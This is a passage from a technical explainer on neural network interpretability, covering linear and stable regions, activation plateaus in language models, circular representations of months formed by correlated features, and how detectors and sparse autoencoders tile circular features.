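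In the trained InceptionV1, this density was lower within classes than between them. The difference was small but very unlikely to be chance (p ≈ 4 × 10⁻⁴⁶), and it grew towards the output. An untrained network showed no such difference. The measure misses any unit that switches on and then off again, and such units should be more common between distant activations. Missing them would lower the measured density between classes, so it cannot explain the result.

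The result is an average over the whole path between two activations, so it doesn't show that the boundaries are concentrated where the predicted class changes. To test this, the paper estimates the density of boundaries at points along the path from one image's activation to another's. In one example from a middle layer, the density was highest halfway along the path, where the predicted class changed several times, but the paper describes the trend as relatively weak. Averaged over 200 such paths, the density rose in the middle of the path in lower layers, but this rise flattened out in later layers.

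A third prediction, that scaling an activation would change the network's answer mainly where it crossed many boundaries, held up only partly. Boundary density peaked about halfway between the activation and the origin in every direction the researchers tried, including random ones, but not in an untrained network. When they scaled activations up, they crossed fewer and fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed often, perhaps partly because class scores can change order within a single region. They concluded that dense boundaries mark at most the inner limit of the range over which a direction keeps its meaning.

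### Objections and replies

Neel Nanda, an interpretability researcher, objected that any ReLU network has such regions, even one with random weights, so their existence is no evidence of what a network has learned. The comparison with an untrained network partly answers this objection by showing that training moves the boundaries between regions, but it does not show that regions make a network easier to understand.

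There are also far too many regions to list. Black and colleagues reply that one can work with groups of similar patterns instead, but each activation then belongs to only one group. If 20 features occur independently, representing every combination takes about a million groups, whereas the directions view needs only 20 directions. Putting "a duck on a sunny day" and "a dog on a sunny day" in separate groups also leaves out what they have in common.

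Black and colleagues acknowledge that clustering allows only one active element at a time. They suggest looking for directions in the space of patterns, so that several could be active together, but they expect these directions to interact and not always combine by simple addition. How much clusters and features overlap is still an open question. *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) treats an SAE's encoder as, in a sense, learning clusters of activations itself, and examines how much of what SAEs find is already present in the geometry of the activations.

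Nanda also pointed to *LayerNorm*, which rescales an activation to a standard length before it enters a transformer layer. Rescaling doesn't affect a feature that is a direction, but it could push an activation out of a meaningful region. The scaling factor depends on all the features present, so it would be hard for a network to control. Training should therefore favour meaningful directions. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's main authors, agreed that this was reasonable but replied that a network can have both meaningful directions and meaningful regions. If every boundary passes through the origin, for example, the regions are in effect directions. He added that regions matter only for what a perfectly linear model cannot explain.

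Nanda answered that the directions view allows for non-linear computation. Researchers can interpret directions before and after a non-linearity and explain how it turns one set of meaningful directions into another, as he did in his analysis of a network that performs modular addition. If he is right, the need to explain non-linear computation is not in itself a reason to prefer regions. Regions would then supplement directions, and their value would depend on how often crossing a boundary changes the effect of a direction in practice.

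### A layer without biases

Sharkey's claim about boundaries through the origin is right about scaling in a network without biases, where every unit has the form ReLU(w·h). Multiplying h by a positive number s multiplies every weighted sum and output in the first layer by s, and the same then happens in each later layer. No sum changes sign, so no unit switches. Each region is therefore a cone, containing the whole ray from the origin through any of its points, and scaling never changes the order of the class scores.

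But a cone usually contains many directions. If we remove the thresholds from the pentagon's readouts, their boundaries are five lines through the origin, which cut the plane into ten wedges of 36°. Readouts 1, 2 and 5 are on in the wedge centred on w₁, and only 1 and 2 are on in the next wedge, centred halfway between w₁ and w₂. Two activations 15° on either side of w₁ have the same pattern, although one is closer to feature 2 and the other to feature 5, so we need the values of the readouts to tell them apart.

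Adding one direction to another can also cross a boundary. At w₁ + s w₂, the weighted sum for readout 5 is 0.309 − 0.809s. Increasing s from zero adds more of feature 2 and lowers this readout until it turns off at about s = 0.38, after which further increases have no effect on it. The effect of a direction therefore depends on the region, even when its meaning doesn't depend on length.

Removing the biases also brings back the interference that the pentagon's thresholds suppressed, so biases are useful in a network that stores features in superposition.

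LayerNorm has a similar effect to removing the biases, but only for the first layer that reads the activation. Apart from the effect of a tiny constant in the formula, that layer receives the same input whatever the activation's length, so its regions are cones in the residual stream even if it has biases. Its output is then added to the unnormalized activation. Doubling the activation doubles that term but not the layer's output, so the next layer reads a different mixture, and scaling can matter from the second layer of a transformer on.

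### How boundaries move during training

The objection that untrained networks have regions too is weaker if training arranges the boundaries to suit the task. Humayun, Balestriero and Baraniuk (2024), in *Deep Networks Always Grok and Here is Why*, followed the boundaries through unusually long training runs. Around each input they usually took 50 nearby points, two along each of 25 perpendicular directions, and counted the units whose weighted sum changed sign across these points. They then passed the points to the next layer and repeated the count. Because the layers distort the neighbourhood, the count only approximates the number of boundaries and is most accurate when the points are very close together.

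In one experiment, a four-layer ReLU network was trained on 1,000 MNIST images for 100,000 steps. The number of boundaries between linear regions near the data first fell, then rose, and began to fall again after about 10,000 steps (2,000 passes through the data, at 200 images per step). At around the same time, the network began to classify adversarial examples correctly, long after it had learned to classify ordinary test images.

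The count near random points also fell, so the boundaries had to be moving somewhere else. Humayun and colleagues calculated the exact boundaries on a plane through three training images. Late in training, the boundaries had gathered around the network's decision boundary, where its predicted class changes. This is stronger evidence than the small density difference in InceptionV1, because it shows the boundaries gathered where the prediction changes.

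They conclude that this migration causes the late improvement, but their evidence is mainly that the number of boundaries near the data falls first, and they acknowledge that they cannot explain why this happens so late. It also does not happen in every network. Batch normalisation, which standardises a layer's activations using statistics from each batch of training data, pulls the boundaries towards the data. When they added it, the late robustness did not appear or came much later. In a network trained on the full ImageNet collection of photographs, the number of boundaries near the data kept rising.

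Earlier studies found only the first fall and rise. *Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep Networks* (2019) reports it along lines through the data, and *Bounding The Number of Linear Regions in Local Area for Neural Networks* (2020) reports it around individual data points. Both covered only 20 epochs of training, which may have been too few for the second fall to appear. Later experiments by Patel and Montúfar reproduced the second fall.

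GELU units do not have exact boundaries, but one can still count those whose weighted sum changes sign. Humayun and colleagues did this for a transformer trained on modular addition and a 12-layer GPT model trained to predict the next character in Shakespeare. They again found that the count near the data fell late in training. This suggests that language models, too, may have areas around typical activations where few units change sign, with most sign changes occurring between those areas.

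### Stable regions in language models

We can look for such areas without counting units by changing an activation and measuring the effect on the output. In *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2*, Heimersheim and Mendel (2024) took the last token's residual-stream activation in an early layer of GPT-2 small and rotated it in random directions, keeping its length fixed. If the activation came from real text, the predictions barely changed until the rotation reached about 40°. Random activations had no such *plateau*.

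They suggested that plateaus might be a form of error correction, which a network may need to stop interference between features from building up. But a commenter on their report pointed out that we would also expect plateaus without superposition. If a model's answers are correct, many slightly different activations have to produce similar answers.

Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024), in *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, studied what lies between two real activations. They ran a model on two prompts and recorded the activations A and B at the last token after the first layer. They then replaced A by

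A + α(B − A)

for 50 values of α between 0 and 1, and measured how far the last layer's activation moved from its original position. The models were from the OLMo and Qwen2 families and had between 0.5 and 7 billion parameters.

One pair of prompts began "The house at the end of the street was" and ended in either "very" or "in". The output hardly changed, then jumped, then hardly changed again. Janiak and colleagues interpret the two flat stretches as stable regions and the jump as the boundary between them. For similar prompts, such as two that differed only in their last word, "mist" or "dust", the output changed at a nearly constant rate. They took this to mean that both activations lay in the same region.

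That last step is less well supported. Janiak and colleagues plotted each distance as a fraction of the final distance, so a straight line doesn't show whether the total change was small. Models with random weights also gave nearly straight lines, and in that case they took the lines as a sign that the model had no stable regions.

The typical jump across 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token passages from English books was steeper in larger models and became steeper during training. On planes through three real activations in OLMo-7B, the output varied smoothly early in training, but later formed distinct areas with increasingly sharp borders. When Janiak and colleagues changed the activation after the seventh layer of Qwen2-1.5B instead of the first, the curve was smoother but still had a clear jump. They saw similar results in several other model families, but not in Gemma.

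It is less clear whether these regions correspond to meanings. In Qwen2-0.5B, pairs of passages without a steep jump consistently ended in the same token, even when the rest of the text was unrelated, while pairs with a very steep jump ended in different tokens. After only one layer, the activation may mainly identify the current token. The "mist" and "dust" example suggests similarity of meaning matters too, but Janiak and colleagues show only a few such pairs.

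### Where the plateaus come from

Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025), in *Activation Plateaus*, traced the effect through the layers of GPT-2 Large. They gradually rotated one activation into the other so that the intermediate activations did not become unusually short. The plateaus were flatter and the boundary sharper when more layers separated the change from the measurement. Earlier layers contributed somewhat more than later ones.

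The plateaus appear to come from the MLP layers rather than the attention layers. Fixing the output of every attention layer at its average over all the steps left the plateaus largely the same, but fixing the outputs of the MLP layers instead made them disappear. A version of GPT-2 Large without LayerNorm produced almost identical curves.

At each step, they calculated the Jacobians of the MLP layers, which describe how each layer's output responds to small changes in its input. The magnitude of these matrices rose sharply at the boundary. The same small change therefore has a much larger effect at the edge of a plateau than on it, which supports Black and colleagues' claim that a direction's effect depends on where one applies it. In steering, for example, adding a direction might have little effect until the activation leaves its plateau.

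Artificial activations built from SAE directions also lack plateaus like those around real activations. In *Evaluating Synthetic Activations composed of SAE Latents in GPT-2*, Giglemiani, Petrova and colleagues (2024) built these activations by adding up SAE latents, in some cases matching the sparsity and angles found in real activations. They moved each one towards a random activation and recorded how soon the distance in a late layer passed a fixed limit. The lack of similar plateaus may mean that the SAE's directions are imperfect, or that real activations combine them in ways the construction did not capture. It does not show that regions would give a better description.

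### Why stable regions are not linear regions

The output changes at a constant rate within a linear region, however high that rate is, whereas within a stable region it changes little, even if the rate varies. The folding network with ten layers has 1,024 linear regions between 0 and 1. Multiplying its output by 0.001 leaves that number unchanged, but the output then never varies by more than 0.001, so the whole interval is one stable region at any tolerance above that. Conversely, the function 100x has one linear region and no stable region of appreciable width.

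The size of a stable region also depends on a chosen tolerance. *Activation Plateaus in Residual Networks* (Nonaka, 2026), a student thesis proposal, defines the plateau around an activation as the connected set of points whose outputs lie within a distance r of that activation's output. A larger r gives a larger plateau that contains the smaller one. Every continuous network has plateaus by this definition, even one with random weights, so the informative measurements in language models are how flat the plateaus are and how sharply they end.

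Janiak and colleagues argue that stable regions are much larger than linear regions. They counted the gates in the last layer of Qwen2-0.5B whose sign differed between two prompts, treating each sign as a rough substitute for a ReLU's state. Typically hundreds or thousands of gates differed, although the output jumped only once between the prompts. But this count compares only the endpoints. If all these gates switched at the jump, each plateau could still be a single linear region of the last layer.

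Shinkle and Heimersheim counted the switches step by step. They treated a GELU unit as on if its output was positive, and divided the number of units that switched by the distance that the MLP layer's input had moved. The density of switches jumped moderately at the edge of the plateau, fairly consistently across layers. A pair of prompts without plateaus showed no such jump. If units also switch inside the plateau at a lower rate, as the moderate size of the jump suggests, then a plateau contains many patterns.

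In a plain ReLU network, the slope of the output along a straight path changes only where a unit switches on or off. If the output is flat, then steep, then flat again, the path must cross at least one boundary between linear regions where the steep stretch begins and another where it ends. But a flat stretch may contain any number of boundaries whose effects on the slope are small or cancel out.

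Shinkle and Heimersheim suggest the OPT language models for a closer test, because their MLP layers use ReLUs. Each unit that is on adds a fixed term to its layer's Jacobian, so one could calculate which units must switch to make the layer more sensitive, and perhaps predict where a plateau ends. One could also keep those units in their original state and see whether the jump disappears. But OPT's attention and LayerNorm are not piecewise linear, so exact linear regions exist only within each MLP layer.

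## Circles formed by correlated features

The toy model can arrange five features around a pentagon in 12 different orders, not counting rotations and reflections. If the features are independent and equally frequent, every order gives the same loss. Twelve months could go around a circle in almost 20 million orders, but Engels and colleagues found that language models represent both the months and the days of the week in circles that follow calendar order.

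The order is also odd because January and February, which often occur in the same text, are neighbours on the circle, so their directions have a large positive overlap. If interference were only a source of error, training should keep the directions of such features at right angles, or at least avoid a positive overlap.

Jake Mendel argued in 2024 that the superposition hypothesis does not account for the circular order of features such as the months. Suppose we had a perfect SAE and told a colleague what every latent means, when it is active, and that the latents' directions are random and nearly orthogonal. The colleague could build a copy of the activation space in which the same features are active on the same inputs. But the directions for the months would not form a circle in the copy, so a later layer that relied on their order could not use it. Sending the SAE's dictionary as well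 would let the colleague reproduce the order, but it would not explain the order any more than sending the network's weights would.

A commenter replied that the dot products between all pairs of directions determine their arrangement up to a rotation, so specifying the dot products already specifies the circle. Mendel's argument still counts against the version of the hypothesis in which only the total amount of interference matters, not which features it comes from. The values of the dot products still need to be explained.

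It is unclear how common such shapes are. Mendel expected the two circles to be typical. But one of the researchers who found them reported that, among about 2,000 clusters of SAE latents from the language model Mistral 7B, only those for weekdays and months looked clearly interesting.

### Interference that helps

Prieto and colleagues propose that the dot products follow the correlations between features in the data. In the toy autoencoder, the readout for feature i adds the interference to the feature's own contribution, ‖wᵢ‖² fᵢ. If the features are independent, the interference carries no information about fᵢ, and the model does best to suppress it. If they are correlated, the other features carry information about fᵢ, so feature i can have a short direction that supplies only part of its value, while the interference supplies the rest. Prieto and colleagues call this *constructive interference*.

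The simplest case is two features that always have the same value f. We can store both in one dimension by giving each the weight 0.71. Then h = 1.41f, and each output is 0.5f from the feature itself plus 0.5f from the other one, which adds up to f. McGrath's arrangement uses these same weights and returns the average of the two values, which is correct here because the values are equal.

This case needs no ReLU, so the two features are in linear superposition. If features are uncorrelated, the R² values that a linear decoder reaches add up to at most m, the number of latent dimensions, which is why two independent features on one axis got an R² of 1/2 each. A linear decoder can therefore recover more than m features accurately only if they are correlated.

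The general rule comes from PCA. The best linear autoencoder projects the data onto its m leading principal components, with a bias that takes care of the averages, so from here on fᵢ means the deviation of feature i from its average. The mean squared error is the variance in the components that the model leaves out. If there is none, the output equals fᵢ, and the interference must be

(1 − ‖wᵢ‖²) fᵢ

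It is then proportional to the value that the model is trying to recover.

### Why the months form a circle

Suppose the covariance of two months depends only on how far apart they are in the year, and write c(d) for months that are d apart. To find the principal components, we can multiply the covariance matrix by a wave with k cycles a year, whose value in month j is cos(30°kj). Entry i of the result is

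Σ c(d) cos(30°k(i + d)) = cos(30°ki) · Σ c(d) cos(30°kd)

where the sums run over all twelve distances round the year. The sine terms drop out because c is the same in both directions. The result is the original wave times a constant, so the wave is a principal component and the constant is its variance. The same holds for sin(30°kj). The twelve components are therefore a sine and cosine pair for each k from 1 to 5, a constant pattern in which all the months rise and fall together, and a pattern that alternates from month to month.

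If the covariance falls steadily from a month to its opposite, no pair has more variance than the one with a single cycle a year. The constant pattern could still come first, for example if texts differ a lot in how many months they mention. If it doesn't, an autoencoder with two latent dimensions keeps the once-a-year pair, and month i gets the direction

wᵢ = (cos 30°i, sin 30°i)/√6

The twelve directions end at evenly spaced points on a circle of radius 0.41, in calendar order. Their dot products are

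wᵢ·wⱼ = (1/6) cos(30°(i − j))

This is 0.167 for a month with itself, 0.144 for neighbours, zero for months three apart, and −0.167 for opposite months.

If January is 1 above its average and every other month is at its average, the output for January is only 0.167, and the outputs for December and February are almost as high. If the deviations instead follow a cosine over the year, from 1 in January to −1 in July, the output for January is exactly 1. January contributes 0.167 of this, and the other eleven months contribute 0.833. July contributes as much as January, because a negative deviation times a negative dot product is positive.

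In a text, a month either appears or doesn't, so the deviations can't follow an exact cosine. Suppose each month appears in half of all texts, and one text mentions only January to June. The outputs for these six months are 0.67, 0.96, 1.12, 1.12, 0.96 and 0.67. For July to December they are 0.33, 0.04, −0.12, −0.12, 0.04 and 0.33. A threshold of 0.5 would recover the right set of months from only two numbers. A ReLU would also improve the outputs slightly by setting the two negative ones to zero.

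### From a circle to opposed pairs

A ReLU autoencoder could use this arrangement or the opposed pairs of the toy model. To see which it learns, Prieto and colleagues generated artificial data with twelve features, one for each month. For each example, they picked a point on the year's circle, blurred it slightly, and switched each month on with a probability that depended on its distance from that point. With their default settings, and ignoring the blur, the probability is 95% for the month at the chosen point, 62% for months two away, and 0.1% for the opposite month.

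The linear autoencoder kept the leading principal components at every latent size. The ReLU autoencoder learned the same circular structure when it had fewer than six latent dimensions. With six to ten dimensions, it represented the features as opposed pairs, and with twelve it gave each feature its own dimension. Twelve features need at least six dimensions to fit as opposed pairs, which suit these data because months on opposite sides of the year hardly ever occur together. With fewer dimensions, opposed pairs would leave out some months, whereas the circle represents all of them, though less accurately.

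Tests with features arranged on a sphere or a figure of eight gave a similar result. The ReLU and linear models agreed at two and three latent dimensions and diverged when there were more.

The circle also has smaller weights than the opposed pairs. On the circle, each of the twelve directions has a squared length of 1/6, for a total of 2. In opposed pairs, each direction needs a length of about 1, so the squared lengths total about 12. In general, the total is m for the projection and about the number of features for a model that relies on filtering. *Weight decay*, a common training method that penalises large weights, should therefore favour constructive interference.

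### Words in Wikipedia

For real text, Prieto and colleagues used the 10,000 most frequent words in WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, after removing very common ones such as prepositions. Each example records which of these words occur in 20 consecutive lines or paragraphs. The features are the words themselves, so their true values are known, and they are correlated as they are in natural language.

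January occurs with February and December more often than with August. PCA on the data's entries for the twelve months produces a circle in calendar order. PCA on the directions a ReLU autoencoder with 1,000 latent dimensions learned for the months also produces a circle in calendar order. A linear decoder recovered the months with an R² of 0.98, and none of their directions were orthogonal, so the months meet the definition of linear superposition.

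That test is easy to pass, because twelve learned directions in 1,000 dimensions will almost never be exactly orthogonal and have ample room to stay distinct. An R² of 0.98 also suggests that the months are not confined to a plane, since the months a text mentions rarely follow a smooth yearly wave. The circle is then only a projection of the twelve directions onto the plane in which they differ most. The calendar order in that plane is better evidence that correlations shaped the directions.

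Prieto and colleagues also did a count over all the words in a model with 800 latent dimensions. With a recovery threshold of 0.5, 522 words were in linear superposition and 4,073 in non-linear superposition. But the 522 were the most frequent words, and 800 dimensions are enough to give each of them a nearly orthogonal direction, so the count doesn't show how many of them benefit from interference.

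In models with a small latent space, the months and the first ten Roman numerals were both arranged in order. As the latent space grew, the months became nearly orthogonal, while the numerals, which are rarer, stayed in order. Words with related meanings also formed clusters when the latent space had 200 dimensions. The clusters faded at 800 dimensions and returned when the researchers added weight decay, as expected from the argument about weight size.

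Even words with an R² below 0.3 clustered by meaning, so an orderly arrangement does not mean that the model represents the words well. In the smallest model, words from medicine, astronomy, chemistry and biology had separate places within a larger science group, although the model could only partly reconstruct many of them. The model seems to learn which words are related before it has the capacity to tell them apart.

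The circle of months also appeared in a two-layer transformer with GELU units, so it does not depend on ReLUs. However, Prieto and colleagues trained this transformer to output which words had occurred so far. An ordinary language model doesn't have to store this list, so correlations between its words may affect the model less.

### A readout that needs its context

The two mechanisms can work together in a single readout. "Beatles" and the surnames of the band's members are too rare to get nearly independent dimensions. When one of these words is the only word in the input, the autoencoder hardly reconstructs it. On real text, though, their R² is above 0.5. In 81% of the test examples that contained "Beatles", the other words brought its output closer to the correct value.

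For example, suppose "Beatles" contributes 0.6 to its own readout, related words together contribute 0.8, and the bias is −0.8. "Beatles" alone gives ReLU(−0.2) = 0, the related words alone give ReLU(0) = 0, and together they give ReLU(0.6) = 0.6. Constructive interference from the related words lifts the sum above the threshold when "Beatles" is present, and the ReLU prevents a false positive when it is absent.

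The region where this readout is on therefore doesn't contain the activation that "Beatles" produces by itself. In the pentagon, this would be a failure, but here it matters little because "Beatles" rarely appears without related words. Whether a region fits a set of features depends on which combinations of features actually occur.

"Christmas" is an intermediate case. It is frequent enough to get an output of 0.2 on its own, and words such as "December" raise that output. When a text lists all twelve months, their contributions almost cancel, so the list alone does not turn the readout on.

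There is no complete theory of which mechanism prevails. Shi and colleagues conclude that correlation alone does not determine this. Features that often occur together may need separate directions or may support each other through aligned ones, depending on the distribution of their values and the training objective.

The autoencoders also have *tied weights*, meaning that they read each feature using the same direction that stores it. In most networks, the layer that reads an activation has its own weights. For example, for twelve uncorrelated features with directions of length 1 evenly spaced in a plane, a formula in the survey by Shi and colleagues implies that the best separate linear readout has one sixth of the error of the tied one. Prieto and colleagues leave the extension to untied weights for future work.

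### Symmetry in language statistics

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, derive the month circle for a simpler kind of model. A *word embedding* model assigns every word a vector, and the dot product of two vectors approximates

log( P(i, j) / (P(i) P(j)) )

Here P(i, j) measures how often words i and j occur near each other, and P(i) P(j) is the value expected if they were unrelated. Karkada and colleagues assume that when i and j are months, this ratio depends only on the time between them, which they call *translation symmetry*. The calculation with sines and cosines then applies again.

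It also gives the size of each wave. In Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly exponentially with the time between them. For an exponential fall and many evenly spaced dates, the amplitude of the wave with n cycles a year is proportional to

1/√(1 + π²σ²n²)

where σ is the time, in half-years, over which the association falls by a factor of e. The amplitude shrinks as n grows, so the circle has the largest amplitude. The next wave, with two cycles a year, bends the circle into a saddle in the third dimension. Karkada and colleagues found this saddle in word embeddings, and Prieto and colleagues saw a similar ripple in their autoencoder.

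The prediction closely matched embeddings trained on Wikipedia and activations from Gemma 2 2B, a language model. The month "May", which is also a common verb, was out of place in the embeddings. In Gemma, putting "The month of the year is" before each name removed most of this distortion in the later layers. A word embedding model has only one vector for each spelling, while a transformer can use context to separate the two meanings.

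The months can form a circle even when they are not correlated with one another. Karkada and colleagues set the co-occurrence of every pair of months to the value expected by chance and recomputed the embeddings, with 1,000 dimensions for 25,000 words. The months still formed a circle in the right order. The information about their order came from seasonal words such as "ski" and "beach", which occur more with some months than others. Ten seasonal words were enough to restore the order, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

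They explain this with a model in which the time of year affects how often many words occur. The more words it affects, the more variance the yearly waves account for. Changing the 144 entries for pairs of months then makes little difference to the embedding, as long as it has only enough dimensions for the leading waves. An embedding with enough dimensions to reproduce every entry would reproduce the altered ones too.

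These theorems apply to word embeddings, and the agreement with Gemma is empirical. *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) notes that such accounts explain a static geometry and usually derive it in simple models. It also reports that the average behaviour of attention over a large body of text correlates strongly with co-occurrence statistics. This may be how word statistics shape the activations of real transformers.

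### Circles that a task demands

Some circles form without any correlation in the data. Prieto and colleagues trained a network on addition modulo 113, where sums that reach 113 start again from zero, like hours on a clock. Every pair of numbers occurred only once, so no number occurred with its neighbours more often than with others. The network's vectors for the numbers still contained circles, because the network needed the sines and cosines of angles to do the addition.

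Prieto and colleagues describe this difference with two kinds of feature. A *presence-coding* feature is a yes-or-no property that a linear classifier can detect, such as whether a word is "cat". A *value-coding* feature is a number that a linear readout returns, such as a latitude or the cosine of an angle. If a network represents both the sine and the cosine of an angle as value-coding features, it has a *coordinate code* for the angle, and plotting them against each other gives a circle even without superposition.

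As a second example, they trained a network to predict in which of eight compass directions one American city lies from another. A linear readout fitted on some of the network's city vectors predicted the coordinates of other cities with an R² of 0.98.

They then tested whether the networks used these numbers by replacing parts of the vectors with their average. The table shows the accuracy on test data.

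| Part of the vectors kept | Modular addition | City directions |
|---|---|---|
| everything | 100% | 97.94% |
| only the value-coding directions | 93.99% | 93.16% |
| everything except those directions | 3.11% | 22.43% |

The first replacement removed more than 90% of the dimensions but lowered each network's accuracy by only a few points. After the second, accuracy on modular addition was close to the 0.9% expected from guessing.

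Prieto and colleagues suggest telling the two kinds of circle apart by checking whether the arrangement matches how the features occur together. It does for the months in Wikipedia, which suggests linear superposition, but not for the numbers in modular addition, which suggests value coding. A circle that comes from correlations is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, because each month is still an ordinary feature with its own direction. A value-coding feature fits the hypothesis less well, because doubling a cosine produces a different cosine or a number outside the cosine's range, rather than a stronger version of the same feature.

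After Karkada and colleagues removed the correlations between months, comparing only the months would have wrongly suggested value coding, even though the model had no task that involved the calendar. The check therefore has to include every word that might carry the same information. In a language model, both causes may be present at once. The months have cyclic correlations in the training text, and a question such as which month comes five months after November calls for arithmetic on a circle. Removing the plane of the circle can show whether the model uses the circle to answer, but not which of the two causes produced it.

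## Angles covered by many detectors

The network that adds numbers modulo 113 uses a coordinate code, which represents each angle by its sine and cosine. In a *tiling code*, many detectors cover the circle, and each is active only on its own arc. A tiling code uses more units, but most are off for any given angle.

The term "value coding" has two conflicting meanings. Neuroscientists use it for a tiling code, because each unit is tuned to one value of the variable. They use "variable coding" when a unit's activity rises and falls with the variable. Prieto and colleagues use "value-coding" for features that make up a coordinate code.

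### Eight detectors on a circle

Suppose an activation h lies in a plane at the point (cos θ, sin θ), and eight ReLU units read it. Their preferred angles φₖ are 0°, 45°, 90° and so on up to 315°, and their outputs are

rₖ = ReLU(cos(θ − φₖ) − 0.707)

These are ordinary ReLU units, because cos(θ − φₖ) is the dot product of h with the unit vector at angle φₖ. Since cos 45° is 0.707, a detector is on when θ is less than 45° from its preferred angle. Any θ between two neighbouring preferred angles therefore turns on exactly those two detectors.

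At 10°, the detector for 0° has an output of 0.278 and the one for 45° has an output of 0.112. The pattern shows that θ is between 0° and 45°, and the two strengths give the place within this arc:

cos θ = r₀ + 0.707

sin θ = 1.414 r₄₅ − r₀ + 0.293

The results are 0.985 and 0.174, the cosine and sine of 10°. Each arc needs its own formula of this kind.

A single linear map for the whole circle does almost as well. If each detector contributes a vector of length rₖ in its preferred direction, these vectors sum to one that points to 12.5° when θ is 10°. With the best scaling, this readout recovers the sine and cosine of θ with an R² of 0.99. A tiling code with evenly spaced detectors is therefore also close to a coordinate code.

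The tiling code lets the next layer read out many more functions of the angle. A linear readout of h itself is always a constant plus one cosine wave, so it has only one peak. Only one detector is on at each of the eight preferred angles, so a linear readout of the detectors can take any values at those angles, such as 1 at 45° and 180° and 0 at the other six.

As in the pentagon, the pattern also depends on the length of h. The table shows which detectors are on at an angle of 10°.

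| Length of h | Detectors that are on |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | none |
| 0.8 | 0° |
| 1 | 0°, 45° |
| 1.5 | 315°, 0°, 45° |
| 5 | 315°, 0°, 45°, 90° |

The eight boundary lines cut the plane into 33 regions, and the circle of radius 1 runs through only eight of them. The pattern of active detectors alone therefore reliably indicates the angle only if the length hardly varies. Removing the thresholds would solve this, as it did for the pentagon, but four detectors would then be on in each arc instead of two.

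### Curve detectors

Some networks have a tiling code among their neurons. In *Curve Detectors*, Cammarata, Goh, Carter and colleagues (2020) studied ten neurons in one layer of InceptionV1 that respond to curved lines. Each neuron responds most strongly to curves of a particular orientation, regardless of their colour or brightness. As the curve turns away from that orientation, the neuron's response falls off in a bell shape and another neuron's response rises.

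Cammarata and colleagues examined one of the ten in detail and found that it was on in only 11% of cases. Before the ReLU, its weighted sum was close to zero for some curves about 45° from its preferred orientation, and most negative for curves further away. The eight idealised detectors behave the same way.

The real detectors are less regular. Barely perceptible changes to a drawn curve could shift a neuron's activation by several standard deviations, so the activations give only a noisy estimate of the angle. The ten neurons also leave gaps in the range of orientations. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) reports that an SAE found curve detectors in those gaps. An SAE latent can read many neurons, so the layer seems to represent the missing orientations with combinations of neurons.

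### Features around a circle

The curve detectors raise the question of why a network would use ten neurons for an angle when two would do. In a note that Anthropic published in May 2023, Chris Olah and Josh Batson studied this with the ReLU autoencoder from "Toy Models of Superposition". They replaced its independent features with a large number of features spaced evenly around a circle. Each data point has a random angle θ and a random magnitude m, and the feature at angle φ has the value

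m cos((φ − θ)/ℓ)

if φ is within 90° × ℓ of θ, and zero otherwise. The length scale ℓ sets how finely the model has to resolve the angle. If ℓ is 1, a data point activates all the features within 90° of it, and if ℓ is 1/4, only those within 22.5°.

With a length scale of 1, a coordinate code in two latent dimensions solves the problem exactly. The features' directions form a circle, h points towards θ with a length proportional to m, and each output is ReLU(wᵩ·h) with no bias. A shorter length scale requires narrower arcs, which are possible in two dimensions only with a threshold. But a fixed threshold gives a wider arc when m is larger, as in the table of lengths, so the reconstruction is no longer exact.

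Olah and Batson found that as they varied the length scale, the model could embed the features in discrete groups, although nothing in the data separates one group from the next. They call this *emergent discretization* and suggest that it may be what researchers mean by features. They describe the results as extremely preliminary, and they saw hints that the grouping at the smallest length scale was an optimisation failure, where training stopped short of the best solution. The experiment makes it plausible that a network would break a continuous variable into pieces, but doesn't establish that this is the best arrangement.

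### Why a sparse autoencoder tiles a circle

An SAE can tile a circle even if the network represents the angle by a plain coordinate code. Suppose the activations lie on a circle of radius 1, and an SAE has N latents with evenly spaced directions, only one of which may be on at a time. If the nearest direction is an angle δ away, the best value for its latent is cos δ, and the squared error is sin²δ. Averaging over all δ up to 180°/N gives

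1/2 − (N/4π) sin(2π/N) ≈ π²/(3N²)

Doubling the number of latents thus cuts the error to roughly a quarter.

Four latents at 0°, 90°, 180° and 270° reconstruct every point exactly if two may be on at once. But a penalty on the sum of the latents favours adding more, for the same reason that it favoured a merged latent in the pentagon. For a point at 45°, the sum is 1.41 with two perpendicular latents and 1 with a single latent at 45°.

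| Latents N | Mean squared error with one latent on | Average sum of latents for an exact reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.182 | 1.273 |
| 8 | 0.050 | 1.055 |
| 24 | 0.0057 | 1.006 |

The last column lists the lowest possible sums. A real encoder can only approximate them, because each latent is a ReLU of a single weighted sum.

Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, trained ReLU SAEs on points from such a circle. SAEs with 4, 8 and 24 latents divided the circle into progressively shorter arcs. Each added latent lowered the loss only slightly, but the loss could keep falling for dozens of latents before it levelled off. The data had no preferred angles, so the arcs came entirely from the SAE and its penalty. Latents that respond to separate arcs are therefore not evidence that the network itself uses a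 tiling code.

### When tiling crowds out rare features

The more latents an SAE uses to cover a circle, the fewer it has left for other features. Michaud and colleagues asked when an SAE would do better to divide a common feature more finely than to learn a rare one. They call a feature that varies along a curve or surface a *feature manifold*. A manifold is a space that looks flat up close.

They assume that each latent serves a single feature and that different features lie in orthogonal subspaces. The expected loss is then

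Σᵢ pᵢ Lᵢ(nᵢ)

where pᵢ is how often feature i occurs, nᵢ is the number of latents assigned to it, and Lᵢ is the loss that remains when it occurs. A simple on-or-off feature needs one latent and gains nothing from a second. If all features were like this, an SAE with N latents would learn the N most common ones.

Adding more latents to a feature manifold can keep lowering the error. With one latent on at a time, a 25th latent on the circle lowers the error by about 0.00045 each time the circle's feature occurs. Ignoring the penalty, a first latent for an on-or-off feature of length 1 lowers the error by 1 each time that feature occurs. Adding the latent to the circle therefore lowers the average error more only if the circle's feature is more than about 2,200 times as common as the on-or-off feature.

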